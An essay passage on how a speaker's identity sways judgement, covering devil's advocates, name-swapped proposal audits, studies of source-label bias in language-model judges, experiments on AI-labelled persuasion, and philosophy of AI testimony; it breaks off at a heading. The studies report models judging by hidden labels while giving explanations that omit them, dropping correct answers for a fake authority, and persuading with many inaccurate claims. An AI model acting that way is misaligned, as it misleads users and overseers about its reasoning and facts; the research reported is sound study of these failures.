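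That experiment changed the results people imagined rather than the speaker, so it supports the trainee's exercise only indirectly. The trainee also has to guess how he would have reacted, and people are often wrong about what influences them. The exercise is best used to find questions to investigate, because the chief's claim may still be true even if it seems doubtful when the trainee imagines the pharmacist making it.

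### Do appointed dissenters work?

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, whatever that person believes. This should make objecting safer, because when a trainee tells his chief that she is wrong, everyone knows she asked him to.

*How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissenters with appointed ones. Each participant considered a compensation case and favoured a low amount. Messages on a screen showed that two other people agreed, while a third wanted a high amount. Some participants believed this was the third person's real opinion, while others had seen the experimenter ask that person to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the messages in advance, so the arguments were identical. The sincere dissenter led participants to consider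 other possibilities, but the devil's advocate mostly prompted them to think of further support for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then measured how many solutions groups produced and how good they were. Some devil's advocates really held the view they argued for, some held the opposite view, and some kept their opinion unknown. Sincere dissenters did better than all three kinds. Believing the argument therefore wasn't enough for a devil's advocate if people knew somebody had assigned it.

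In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere dissenter's objection is also evidence that they found something convincing, whereas an appointed dissenter would have objected anyway, so the fact that they objected has a likelihood ratio of 1. This justifies giving less weight to the appointed dissenter's opinion, but not thinking less about the reasons, which were the same in both cases.

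Appointed dissent may still be better than none. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* studied 25 groups that used either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, in which people build a rival plan from opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer. Neither method involved sincere dissent, so the study can't show how far either falls short of it.

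The chief can't appoint someone to disagree sincerely, but she can invite a colleague who already disagrees and make sure that disagreeing doesn't damage anyone's evaluation. If nobody disagrees, a devil's advocate may at least give a timid trainee an excuse to raise a real doubt, though the chief may mistake his doubt for part of the exercise.

### Auditing a committee with swapped names

An organisation can also test how much names affect its own decisions. Suppose a hospital writes two proposals for a new clinic. The strong one includes results from a successful pilot, and the weak one doesn't. It puts either a director's name or a trainee's name on each, then gives 200 staff one of the four versions at random. Their average ratings, out of 10, are as follows:

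| Proposal | Director's name | Trainee's name | Effect of the director's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Weak | 6 | 3 | +3 |

The raters noticed the difference in quality under both names, but the weak proposal under the director's name scored as well as the strong one under the trainee's. The director's name added 2 points to the strong proposal and 3 to the weak one. Quality made a difference of 3 points under the trainee's name but only 2 under the director's. This may be because people scrutinised the director less, or because raters avoid giving scores of 9 or 10, which would leave less room for the name to help a strong proposal.

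The extra point for the weak proposal could also be due to chance. If 50 people rate each version and their individual scores typically vary by about 2 points, the margin of error is about 0.8 points for each name effect and about 1.1 points for the difference between them. Both effects are clearly real, but the one-point difference is within its margin of error. The hospital would need more raters to tell whether that difference is real, and more pairs of proposals to tell whether the pattern is general.

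Even a perfectly precise audit couldn't show that the raters were biased. The hospital assigned the names at random, so they carry no information about these proposals, but the raters don't know that. Directors' proposals may usually turn out better, perhaps because directors know about problems that the proposals don't mention. A rater who had learned this from experience could give the same scores as one who was merely impressed by titles.

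To tell bias from justified trust, the hospital has to check how real proposals turned out. It could take old proposals with known results, remove the names, and ask people to rate them. Suppose each extra point in these blind ratings goes with a success rate 8 percentage points higher, and directors' proposals succeeded 12 percentage points more often than trainees' proposals with the same rating. A director's name would then justify adding 12 / 8 = 1.5 points. The committee in the audit added 2 or 3, so its trust in directors would be partly justified but too strong. If directors' proposals had succeeded no more often than trainees' proposals with the same rating, none of the advantage would have been justified.

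The records can mislead too. The hospital has results only for proposals it funded, so it may have to fund a few low-rated ones to learn whether it has been rejecting good ideas. Also, directors' clinics may succeed because managers give them better staff. In that case the name predicts success, but only because of the director's power. The trainee's proposal might have done just as well with the same help.

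*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* compared ratings from reviewers who saw the authors' names with ratings from reviewers who didn't. The two sets of ratings were about equally good at predicting whether a submission was eventually published, and neither predicted how good the accepted talks would be. So the names didn't seem to help reviewers recognise better work. However, publication is an imperfect test, because later reviewers may have seen the names and favoured the same people.

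### Asking a language model to remove or ignore the speaker

A hospital could ask a language model to rewrite every proposal in the same plain style before anyone reads it. This would hide the author's name and signs of status in the writing, such as a confident tone or a foreign speaker's grammar. It wouldn't hide the subject, which may be enough to identify them. Rewriting can also change the argument. A model might turn "may help some patients" into "helps patients", or hide a missing step so that a weak argument seems sound. Authors should therefore check the new version before anyone judges it.

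Another option is to have a language model judge the argument. A model has no career to protect, but the named source may still affect its judgment. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no source and once with each of nine sources, such as "a person from China" or another model.

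With no source given, the models' average agreement with the statements was generally above 90 per cent. Attributing the same statements to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.18 points overall and 24.43 points on international politics. Whether the source was a person or an AI made much less difference, usually under one point.

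In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when it was attributed to "a person", and at zero when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support China's official position. Similarly, the rating from Grok 2, made by the American company xAI, fell from 95 per cent to zero for a statement supporting public healthcare when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judged the statements from the viewpoint they expected the author to have. If so, the ratings partly reflected how typical a statement was of its author, rather than whether it was right.

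Models trained on similar text may share the same errors, so their high agreement without a source doesn't show that they were right. The ratings also measured agreement with a position rather than the quality of an argument. Still, the text was identical, so the change in ratings came from the source label.

Labels that suggest expertise also affect models' judgments. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two answers or stories, each labelled with a source, then swapped the labels and asked again. Models preferred work labelled as human to work labelled as AI, and work labelled as AI to work labelled as from an unknown source. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source than when the labels were reversed,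 but its explanations never mentioned the expert.

Across all the labels tested, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. People also seem to rely on names more when quality is harder to judge. Labels giving the author's gender had little effect. Like Cohen's students, the models gave respectable reasons that left out the label, which matters for anyone who relies on a model's stated reasons. However, the models were already old by 2026 and judged only 100 pairs of each kind.

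Newer models have similar problems. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose 20 story ideas from a list of 200 and then rate one another's choices. The wording of each idea was the same whichever model chose it, so style couldn't reveal the source. On a scale from 1 to 7, a set of ideas scored about 4.9 when labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 when labelled "another language model", regardless of who had chosen it. Without labels, the models' apparent preference for their own choices largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that hardly distinguished between them, giving one of two neighbouring scores at least 81 per cent of the time on every measure. Hiding the source worked here, although ordinary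 prose would give a model more clues about its author.

A model can also give up a correct answer when told that an authority disagrees. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. Seven of the eight models abandoned 45 to 88 per cent of the answers they had previously got right. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) likewise found that models departed further from their own reasoning as the endorser's rank rose.

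Some of this deference may be reasonable, because a source that really has been verified is usually right. The models had no way to check the claim, and a person who was unsure of the answer might have given in as well. But anyone can type the word "verified", which is a danger for a model judging arguments. The source note had a larger effect on most of the models than a user claiming to be an expert. When Kumar and Chopra altered three models internally to suppress one kind of deference, much of the other remained. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained not to flatter its users will also resist false claims of authority.

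Anyone using a model as a judge can run the hospital's audit at almost no cost. The German science news service idw reports advice from the Zurich research to ask the same question with and without the source, and to score evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately. If the score changes when only the name does, the user should rely on the score given without the name, then decide separately how much weight to give the author's record. The user should also swap names on arguments of known quality, because a model that gives a sound proof and a broken one the same score would pass the first test.

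## Do arguments persuade differently when people know an AI made them?

Suppose the hospital's AI system, rather than the chief, writes the sentences about the patient's kidneys and recommends the second drug. The system has no rank and doesn't write the trainee's evaluation. He might trust it more than he would a colleague because its developers trained it on more medical text than anyone could read, or less because it has never examined a patient. Researchers can measure the effect of the label by giving people the same words and changing only whether they are attributed to an AI or a person.

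### From forecasts to arguments

Early experiments mostly used forecasts and estimates, which came without reasons. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even if they had seen the algorithm do better, a pattern they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the people who avoided the algorithm had seen it fail.

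*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes work by Karinshak and colleagues on messages encouraging vaccination. People rated AI-written messages above real ones from the CDC, the American public health agency, when they didn't know the source, but preferred the CDC's when they could see it. All these studies used much weaker AI systems than today's, on people who had little experience of them. People can also rate a message highly without being persuaded by it.

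### One message under three labels

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans in July 2024 how much they agreed with a position on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Participants then read a short message supporting the position and gave their opinion again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all four messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors.

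One group was told that the message came from an expert AI model trained in US policy, another that it came from a human policy expert, and a third was given no author. People in the labelled groups first picked which of ten supposed models or experts they would hear from, which made the label hard to miss. All measures in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Label | Increase in agreement | How accurate the message seemed | Willingness to share it |
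|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

The messages moved people by 9.74 points on average, and none of the differences between labels was statistically significant. In the AI group, 94.6 per cent believed the label, as did 89.3 per cent of the human group, so disbelief doesn't explain the lack of a significant difference.

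### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

Gallegos and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and human labels, but the AI label may still have had a small effect. After adjusting for people's prior opinions, they estimated that it made a message 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label did. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, ran from 2.89 points less persuasive to 0.80 points more. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a penalty of five points, but a penalty of two points is well within the interval.

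A two-point difference matters here because the message moved people by only about ten points. The largest penalty in that range, 2.89 points, is 27 per cent of the 10.73-point shift under the human label. Compared with no label, the AI label could have reduced the message's effect by 1.73 points or increased it by 1.96, about a fifth of the effect either way.

The researchers planned for a sample of about 1,500 people, which would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference. The same chance of detecting a one-point difference would require nine times as many people, or about 13,500, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision.

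The average difference could also be near zero because the AI label made some people more receptive and others less. Gallegos and colleagues checked whether the label's effect varied with party, education, age, knowledge of the topic or experience with AI. They found a difference only for age, with older participants moving about 3.1 points less under the AI label than under the human one. This difference may be real, but it only just reached significance after they corrected for testing five characteristics.

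The experiment also compared two kinds of expert, so readers who found an expert AI and a policy expert equally credible could have taken full account of the source and still responded the same way to both. Each message contained testimony from other speakers. The one on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and quoted the climate scientist Alan Robock. Changing the label changed the argument's stated author but not Robock's authority, so the null result shows less about an argument that names no one.

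Several governments have proposed or passed laws requiring labels on AI-generated content. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the experiment, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), concludes that such labels may make content more transparent but can't be relied on to make it less persuasive. That seems right for messages like those in the experiment. People may still want to know whether AI wrote what they are reading, whether or not it changes their minds.

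### When labels lower credibility

Other researchers have found that AI labels do have an effect, usually when they ask people to rate a text. Readers tend to rate news as slightly less credible when they think an AI wrote it. In an experiment on science communication with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI authorship lowered the perceived credibility of correct information but not of false information. If that is typical, labels make readers worse at telling correct information from false.

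Some experiments find no effect because participants overlook the label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5 per cent of participants who saw a text labelled as AI-written later said it had named no source. A null result from such an experiment is weak evidence of how readers respond when they know an AI wrote the text.

Strong arguments may partly compensate for an AI label. Ji and Zhang found that the label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but less so when the arguments were strong, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. The review doesn't specify whether "strong" meant logically better or merely more convincing, a problem older persuasion research also had.

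*Label Over Logic?* (2026) avoids that problem by using news comments with and without logical fallacies. Each of 505 participants judged both kinds under one of five conditions: human author, AI author, two mixtures of human and AI, or no label. The design can show whether a label changes how well people notice bad reasoning, as well as how much they like a comment overall. If an AI label made readers more careful, the gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments would widen. The researchers conclude that source labels bias people's judgements of fallacies more than language models' judgements. Because judging a comment is different from being persuaded by it, the experiment complements the one by Gallegos and colleagues and does not contradict it.

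### Conspiracy theories and saving face

An AI might persuade people better than a human could when changing one's mind is embarrassing. The shame that Locke said makes people defer to authorities can also keep them from conceding to another person. Someone who has defended a conspiracy theory for years may find it easier to concede to a machine than to a person who could gloat.

The question arose from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo discuss conspiracy theories with 2,190 people who believed them. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, most participants still believed their theory afterwards.

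*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI's arguments persuade people less when they know an AI is making them. The researchers told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", but GPT-4o wrote the replies in every case. Participants' confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and their confidence in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. These drops did not differ significantly between the two labels.

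The word "expert" didn't explicitly identify the partner as human. When participants in that group later described the conversation, 45 per cent wrote as if their partner had been human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Those who thought they had talked to a human changed their minds about as much as those who suspected an AI, so embarrassment at being corrected by a human doesn't seem to have kept people from changing their minds.

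In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues expected the AI label to help more when the subject was personal. They recruited people in Britain and the United States who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with them about a conspiracy theory they believed. Some participants knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make these human identities convincing.

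Contrary to the prediction, confidence in the theory fell less under the AI label (about 7 points) than under the human label (about 13). The interval for the difference ran from 2.6 to 9.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The advantage of the human label could be partly due to who remained in the sample. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 182 under the human label. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, and such people stayed in the AI group. If the 87 had shifted by 7 points, like the AI group, the advantage would have dropped from about 6 points to 4. If they hadn't shifted at all, it would have been less than 2. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, which is reassuring, but they could still have responded differently.

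If the difference is real, status can't easily explain it, because a trainee social worker has little authority on vaccines. Participants did rate the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made the partner seem neutral.

### When people think the AI is on the other side

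To test whether an AI's perceived neutrality affects how well it persuades, researchers have to vary that perception before the conversation starts. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, did this in an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. Each participant then discussed that belief with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it.

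Some participants first read a warning that the model's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. A stronger version added a picture of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34 per cent completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22 per cent after the stronger one.

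People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. If they had been using the source as a shortcut, they would have just stopped listening. DiGiuseppe and Robison think partisan loyalty made them look for objections.

The warning was about the speaker's allegiance, whereas readers can't tell from an AI label alone whose side the speaker is on. This may be why the label made so little difference in most of the experiments on persuasion. It doesn't follow that doubt about honesty matters several times more than being an AI, because the 28 per cent reduction is proportionally about the same as the largest penalty that Gallegos and colleagues' data allow. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained after a direct attack on the speaker, so most of it must have come from something other than the speaker.

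### What does the persuading?

The amount of information in the AI's replies is the most likely reason the conspiracy dialogues persuade people. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the dialogues in an experiment with 1,297 people, and the persuasive effect persisted despite most of the changes. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, says the factual content of the replies was the main cause.

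Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, then compared people's opinions with those of a group who had no such conversation. Each model followed one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and providing facts and evidence.

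Models that used facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in a dialogue than in a 200-word message.

Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between all experimental conditions. The researchers assigned the strategies at random but not the number of claims, so some of this association could come from other things the information strategy changed.

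More claims don't necessarily mean better evidence. Ten studies of the second drug can persuade the trainee because he weighs each one, or because ten sounds like a lot. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo found that students with little at stake agreed more with nine arguments than with three, even when the arguments were weak. We can't tell from the British data whether people weighed the claims or responded to their number.

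### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

If people are persuaded by information, an AI has an obvious advantage over a person, who can't type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a 1,154-person persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers who canvass the public, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

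| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims and moved people by 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

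The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then limited it to a similar speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so these experiments can't measure the effect of labeling an argument as AI-made. Many listeners could presumably guess from a 300-word reply that arrived in under a second. The slower AI seemed 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale but was less persuasive. If seeming human had been a large advantage, it should have offset some of the loss from slowing the AI down. Listeners also thought the slower AI's arguments were weaker and that they had learned less from it, as one would expect if it was less persuasive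 because it said less.

The AI also persuaded listeners more than human canvassers did when agreeing cost money. Listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. They gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI, and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than people who had discussed something unrelated.

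Most of this persuasion had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a later donation decision.

### Persuasive and inaccurate

An argument's persuasive force can differ greatly from the strength of its evidence when a speaker produces claims faster than anyone can check them. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of the models' claims accurate overall, but changes that made the models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

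| What changed | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o replaced an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picked the most persuasive of several replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Researchers trained the model to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Researchers told the model to make things up | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

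In the last row, telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so falsehoods don't seem to persuade people better than truths. The cause is probably that a model that has to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones. The combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

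In the 2026 experiments, listeners rarely noticed false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as closely associated with feeling well informed as true ones were. This applied to human speakers too, and some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans. But a false claim is easier to miss in a conversation with 37 claims than in one with five.

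A listener can also adopt a wrong answer that comes with no reasons. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82 and 46 per cent.

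Those radiologists had the image in front of them and were trained to read it, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why they followed the AI's wrong suggestions. Some deference would have been reasonable if the system was usually right, and experience clearly helped them resist its errors. But the researchers didn't test the same wrong suggestions attributed to a senior colleague, so the radiologists may have been deferring to AI in particular or to any confident second opinion.

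### People and situations still untested

The persuasion experiments described here were mostly conducted in English with paid volunteers in Britain and the United States. In most of them, people had agreed to take online surveys about politics or public questions, and many were used to chatbots. Someone who dislikes AI enough to avoid such surveys might react much more strongly to an AI label. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that most people had no firm opinion about, so their study doesn't show how a label would affect arguments on abortion or immigration.

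Research is also lacking on decisions about the listener's own life. A patient deciding whether to have an operation has more reason to care who is advising her than a volunteer reading about student athletes, and the COVID-19 result suggests that labels may matter more for health. Researchers would need to give patients making real choices the same advice from a doctor and from an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their human persuaders were strangers. A patient's own doctor of twenty years might be more persuasive than a debater.

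None of these speakers had any power over the listener. A trainee who rejects advice from an AI system his hospital has bought may have to explain himself to the chief if the patient gets worse, while nobody will blame him for following it. He might then go along with the system for the same reasons he goes along with the chief. An experiment could test this by giving doctors the same AI advice, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and varying whether their supervisor would see that they had overruled it.

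## How should a listener weigh an argument made by an AI?

Whether or not the chief is watching, the trainee has to decide how much the AI system's argument should change his mind. One view is that he should judge the text on its merits, because a good reason is good whatever produced it. The other is that a text loses much of its value when nobody vouches for it.

The first view is most convincing for a machine-checked proof. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof against a small set of logical rules. If an AI's proof passes, the AI's past errors don't matter. A mathematician still has to trust the proof assistant and read the statement it checked, since the AI may have proved something slightly different from the theorem people wanted, but neither requires trusting the AI.

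TsviBT, who writes on LessWrong, defends the second view in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). TsviBT argues that the thought behind a text still matters once we have the text itself, so two identical texts may deserve different responses if different processes produced them. When a person asserts something, she puts some of her reputation at risk, and readers remember how often she is right about each subject. They can ask what she meant or which alternatives she rejected, and see her view change as she keeps thinking. TsviBT thinks that text from the language models of 2025 offered none of this, so anyone who published it as their own gave readers nobody to engage with.

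This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that a fully understood argument makes its author irrelevant, because his claim covers only complete arguments. TsviBT is mostly concerned with ordinary statements, which readers find hard to verify.

One commenter on the essay compared two imaginary posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. If a computer shows that the 2,000-digit number enters a loop that doesn't include 1, the conjecture is false, whoever found the number. The second post is a collection of interviews with Vietnam veterans about human rights abuses. If an AI made up the interviews, they are worthless, however realistic they sound.

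Most texts mix the two kinds of content. The commenter was thinking of a LessWrong post that its author had written with the help of Claude, an AI model. The post mentioned his unsupervised time online as a teenager, which readers couldn't check. He later published his original draft, which contained the remark word for word.

Other commenters thought TsviBT underestimated the models. One pointed out that GPT-5 had written code, looked things up and corrected itself while working on a problem, though it learned nothing lasting from the exchange. TsviBT replied that this was not the kind of investigation that produces new concepts. An AI will answer follow-up questions more patiently than most authors. But each answer is new text and may not reveal what produced the original argument, just as the models that favoured an expert's label never mentioned the label in their explanations.

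### Can an AI testify?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making an assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing something, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. They argue that a language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model further trained to be correct may meet it but still fails the second. A developer can retrain a model that makes false claims, but a listener can't hold the model accountable for misleading them.

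Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a similar problem among researchers. Philosophers largely accept that scientists need trust as well as reliance when they can't check one another's work, and that trust is possible only between agents who can hold one another accountable. Many fields now use opaque AI systems that don't fit this account.

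Some philosophers would rather adjust the concept of testimony. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* argues that AI systems testify, and rejects Ori Freiman's term "quasi-testimony" for what they do. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests that philosophers should, where appropriate, treat an AI as if it were a human testifier.

The trainee doesn't have to settle this dispute, because an AI's answer can be good evidence even if it isn't testimony, as a thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever. The dispute does show that an AI, unlike a colleague, has no reputation to give it a reason to be careful. A colleague's reputation also gives the trainee a record of how often she is right. An AI can have such a record too, often a better one than any colleague's, because researchers can ask it thousands of questions with known answers.

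A person can supply the accountability. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their own behalf. If the pharmacist checks the AI's argument and sends it to the ward under her name, the trainee can hold her accountable for it. If she forwards it unread, he may wrongly think she vouches for it. As another commenter on TsviBT's essay observed, much the same would be true if she had hired a ghostwriter.

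### Should the AI's answer replace the trainee's own reasons?

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems are epistemic authorities, meaning roughly that they are much better placed than their users to reach the truth on some subject. He asks whether their answers should replace the users' own reasons, as Zagzebski proposed for human authorities.

Lange thinks the usual objections to this view are stronger for AI. A doctor who defers to another doctor can often reconstruct her reasoning. If he defers to a system that gives only a verdict, he gives up his own reasons without getting any to replace them. The system's good record may also lead him to assume that its verdict already accounts for everything he knows.

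Lange would rather treat the AI's answer as one reason among others. He recommends withholding or reconsidering deference in four situations:

- the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system
- the system shows signs of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, Lange says, the user should defer. His rule and the view he rejects therefore lead to the same choice in many everyday cases. But a trainee who has kept his own reasons can notice when an exception applies. For example, the AI can't have considered the night nurse's two bad reactions if nobody entered them in the records.

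*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, even when their predictions are highly accurate. Even if that is right, a system's high rate of correct answers is still evidence that its next answer is correct.

### Why the usual signs of credibility fail

A sign of credibility is useful if speakers who are right show it more often than speakers who are wrong. A junior colleague who barely understood the second drug would struggle to write four clear pages about it, so a clear memo is some evidence that he understands it. The memo would also have taken him an evening, and few people spend that long on a claim they haven't thought about. A language model can write the same four pages in seconds, and they will be just as fluent even if the central claim is false.

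An AI's confidence is also a poor guide to whether it is right. TsviBT found, when asking about reproductive biology, that models were much less likely than people to say they didn't know. Lange says that AI systems don't show the hesitation and self-doubt that warn listeners about a human expert, but this is an overstatement, because models do sometimes express doubt. That doubt helps a listener only if the model is wrong more often when it says it is unsure, and the trainee can't learn that from one conversation.

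DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), applies tests of human expertise to language models. DuVall argues that one of Goldman's tests, how well a speaker answers objections, tells us little about a language model because it can reply instantly to almost any objection, rightly or wrongly, whereas a human expert with no good answer would probably not reply. A trainee who loses an argument to an AI is therefore in much the same position as Scott Alexander reading Velikovsky, and shouldn't treat feeling defeated as strong evidence that the AI is right.

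DuVall thinks language models do better on another of Goldman's tests, agreement with other experts, because their training text contains the consensus. But a model that repeats what most doctors wrote adds little evidence of its own, like the followers in Goldman's example who repeat their guru's views.

Asking the same model again doesn't provide an independent second opinion. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions about drugs correctly. If five colleagues were each this accurate and made unrelated mistakes, an answer they all gave would be 99.9 per cent likely to be right. If five copies of the model always agreed, their answer would still be only 80 per cent likely to be right. When copies disagree, a listener learns that the answer depends partly on chance.

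### What can replace them

The best substitute is measured accuracy on questions like the trainee's. Suppose the hospital tests its AI on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about drugs, and it gets 950 right. Only 40 of the questions concern patients with failing kidneys, and it gets 24 of those right. If it is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, its overall score gives its answers a likelihood ratio of 19, but its score on the kidney questions gives a ratio of only 1.5. Forty questions are too few to measure its accuracy precisely, but they are enough to show that 19 is far too high for kidney patients.

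The hospital also has to use questions that weren't in the model's training data, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model. DuVall warns that good answers can come from a bad process, and imagines a man who gets his opinions on microbiology from a fortune-telling toy that happens to be right. Luck might explain a few right answers, but it is unlikely to explain hundreds of them on new questions.

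Sources also help if the trainee opens them and checks that they exist, support the AI's claim, and apply to patients like his. They can also reveal that apparently separate claims have a common origin. In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. The trainee can't check for a shared source if an AI writes only that "doctors generally agree", but if it cites two review articles, he may find that both depend on the same small trial.

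The listener can also ask a second system from a different developer, without showing it the first system's answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4 per cent of questions, and an answer they share is 94 per cent likely to be right. If both are wrong on 15 per cent of questions, that likelihood falls to 83 per cent, hardly better than one system alone.

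### The developer behind the AI

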